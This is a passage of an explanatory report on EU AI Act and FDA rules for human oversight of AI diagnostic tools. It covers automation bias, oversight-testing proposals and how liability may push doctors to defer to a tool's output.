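The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk, including diagnostic software that must undergo an outside assessment under the medical-device rules. The Act defines a "provider" as whoever develops a system and puts it on the market, and a "deployer" as whoever uses it professionally (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). For a diagnostic tool, these would usually be the manufacturer and the hospital.

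The European Commission's *Article 14* (an online copy of the text as of 27 July 2026) requires the provider to design the tool so that people can oversee it effectively. The provider must enable these people to understand the tool's limits, detect anomalies, interpret its output and override it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of their possible tendency to over-rely on the tool, which the Act calls automation bias.

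Awareness is a low standard because the Australian students and Pakistani physicians in the earlier experiments knew their tools could be wrong and still missed errors.

The hospital's main duty, set out in the European Commission's *Article 26*, is to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The July 2026 amendments left this sentence unchanged, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows.

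The "necessary support" in Article 26 could arguably include enough time to check the output. The article does not define competence or require a test of it. According to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, organisations tend to offer an organisational chart as proof of competent oversight. A hospital's chart could show that its overseers are consultant radiologists, but in the Dratsch experiment even very experienced radiologists gave the right category less than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

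Article 26 also requires hospitals to monitor the tool, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and keep its logs for at least six months, or longer if its purpose calls for it. Six months would be too short for breast screening, where a missed cancer may not cause symptoms for a year or more. A hospital that had deleted the logs by then could not find out whether the tool had flagged the cancer.

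Article 4, on AI literacy, applies to all AI systems, not only high-risk ones. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) weakened it. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff were AI-literate, but now they must "take measures to support" the development of AI literacy and need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. A hospital could therefore comply by offering a course, even if its doctors learned nothing from it.

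The same regulation postponed the duties for high-risk systems.

| Duty | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Article 4 (AI literacy) | Now, with the weaker wording since 27 July 2026 |
| Articles 14 and 26, for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as emergency triage | From 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 14 and 26, for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |

Many tools will be exempt from Articles 14 and 26 for longer. If a manufacturer put a model of diagnostic software on the market before the relevant date, the high-risk duties apply only once its design changes significantly. A private hospital could buy an unchanged copy in 2029 and have no duty under Article 26 to assign a competent overseer. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include those for public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

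The European Commission must also decide by August 2027 which requirements it can relax for products already covered by equivalent safety rules. For some medical devices, it may relax the design requirements in Article 14, which are meant to help human overseers, but this power does not cover the duty in Article 26 to provide competent overseers.

### The FDA's guidance on decision support

American law treats the clinician's ability to check software as a reason to regulate some of it less. Under a 2016 statute, decision-support software is not a medical device if it meets four criteria. The fourth requires that the software be intended to let health professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations. The current version of the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software*, dated 29 January 2026, explains how the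 agency interprets these criteria.

Software that analyses medical images fails the first criterion, so tools that read mammograms or detect polyps remain regulated devices. But an LLM that suggests diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and blood tests could avoid regulation. The FDA considers that software offering a single specific diagnosis fails the third criterion, but it does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate, for example when the alternative diagnoses are "highly improbable".

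This exception is weakest when the software is wrong. In the low-sodium example, the alternatives to SIADH looked improbable only because the LLM had made a mistake.

The FDA is stricter about software for urgent decisions. According to CITI Program, such software generally fails the fourth criterion because clinicians do not have time to review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA also warns that people are especially likely to over-rely on automated suggestions in urgent settings. An LLM that recommended a blood thinner for sudden chest pain would therefore probably count as a device. But Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA has not made clear which decisions are time-critical. A doctor with 15 patients to see before lunch may also lack time to review a non-urgent recommendation.

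To make review possible, the FDA recommends that the software or its label describe the data behind it, the results of clinical validation, its known limitations and any missing or unusual inputs for the patient. The last of these could be very useful, because if the software showed that nobody had entered a blood pressure for the other arm, the doctor might measure it and discover the torn aorta. However, this is only advice. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the document, includes the agency's standard note that "should" means recommended but not required.

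The fourth criterion covers what the software lets a doctor review. A doctor can review the basis for an answer and still accept a wrong one, as some of the dermatology physicians in the citation study did.

### Testing what the rules presume

European and American rules are both based on the assumption that a clinician with the right information can recognise a wrong output, but none of Article 14, Article 26 or the FDA's four criteria includes a test of whether she can. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) says it is still difficult to define when oversight is effective, or when overseers understand a system's limitations well enough. The European Commission is due to publish guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26, and these could define competence more precisely.

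The AI Act sets stricter oversight rules for some other uses of AI. When a system identifies someone remotely, for example from their face, at least two competent people must generally verify the match separately before anyone acts on it. The Act does not require this for a cancer diagnosis. A second reader would not guarantee safety, since both readers might defer to the tool, but the rule at least specifies what the overseers must do.

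Regulators could also ask manufacturers for evidence of oversight. Sánchez describes a trial of software that screened 900 people with diabetes for eye disease without a specialist checking its results. The software detected 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of people without the disease, which met the targets set for FDA review. Because no specialist would correct the software's errors, the trial had to show that it was accurate enough on its own.

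If a manufacturer instead relies on clinicians to catch its tool's errors, a regulator could reasonably ask how many they catch. To find out, the manufacturer could show clinicians a mix of the tool's real errors and correct outputs, then report how often they catch the errors and how often they override correct outputs. This would cost more than a warning in the instructions, but many manufacturers already run studies in which clinicians read scans with and without the software.

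### Liability when the doctor and the tool disagree

A patient who sues a doctor for negligence generally must show that the care fell below an acceptable professional standard and that this caused harm. Whether the doctor followed or rejected a tool's advice does not settle the case by itself. If the doctor in the chest-pain example gave the blood thinner, a court would probably ask whether a competent doctor would have noticed the unequal blood pressures. If a radiologist dismissed a mark that turned out to be cancer, the court would ask whether the area looked harmless at the time.

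In practice, the radiologist may find it harder to defend herself. The patient's lawyer can show the court an image with a box around the cancer, and anyone who knows the outcome will struggle to imagine how faint the shadow looked to her at the time. If she had followed a false mark instead, the patient might have had an unnecessary biopsy, which is much less likely to lead to a lawsuit.

Fear of liability may therefore encourage doctors to agree with the tool. Investigating whatever it flags is legally safer for them, and if they miss a cancer it did not flag, they can point out that the software missed it too. The pressure to investigate flags could benefit some patients, but it would also make doctors less willing to override false alarms. Fear of liability also gives them little reason to search an unmarked image more carefully.

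AI also makes responsibility harder to assign. Sánchez notes that an identifiable clinician is accountable for an unaided decision, whereas the developer, the hospital and the user share accountability for one made with AI. A developer could argue that it intended its software only to support the doctor's judgement. The doctor could reply that the hospital gave her two minutes per patient and no training. In England, NHS hospitals usually pay negligence claims against their employees, so they have a financial reason to find out whether their doctors can catch a tool's errors.

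Liability could also undermine commit-first workflows. If a doctor correctly records "aortic dissection" but changes it to "heart attack" after seeing the tool's answer, the hospital has written evidence that she had the right diagnosis and abandoned it. Doctors who worry about this might record vague first answers, which would be less useful for learning and monitoring. A hospital could promise not to use first answers in disciplinary proceedings, but a court might still ask to see them.
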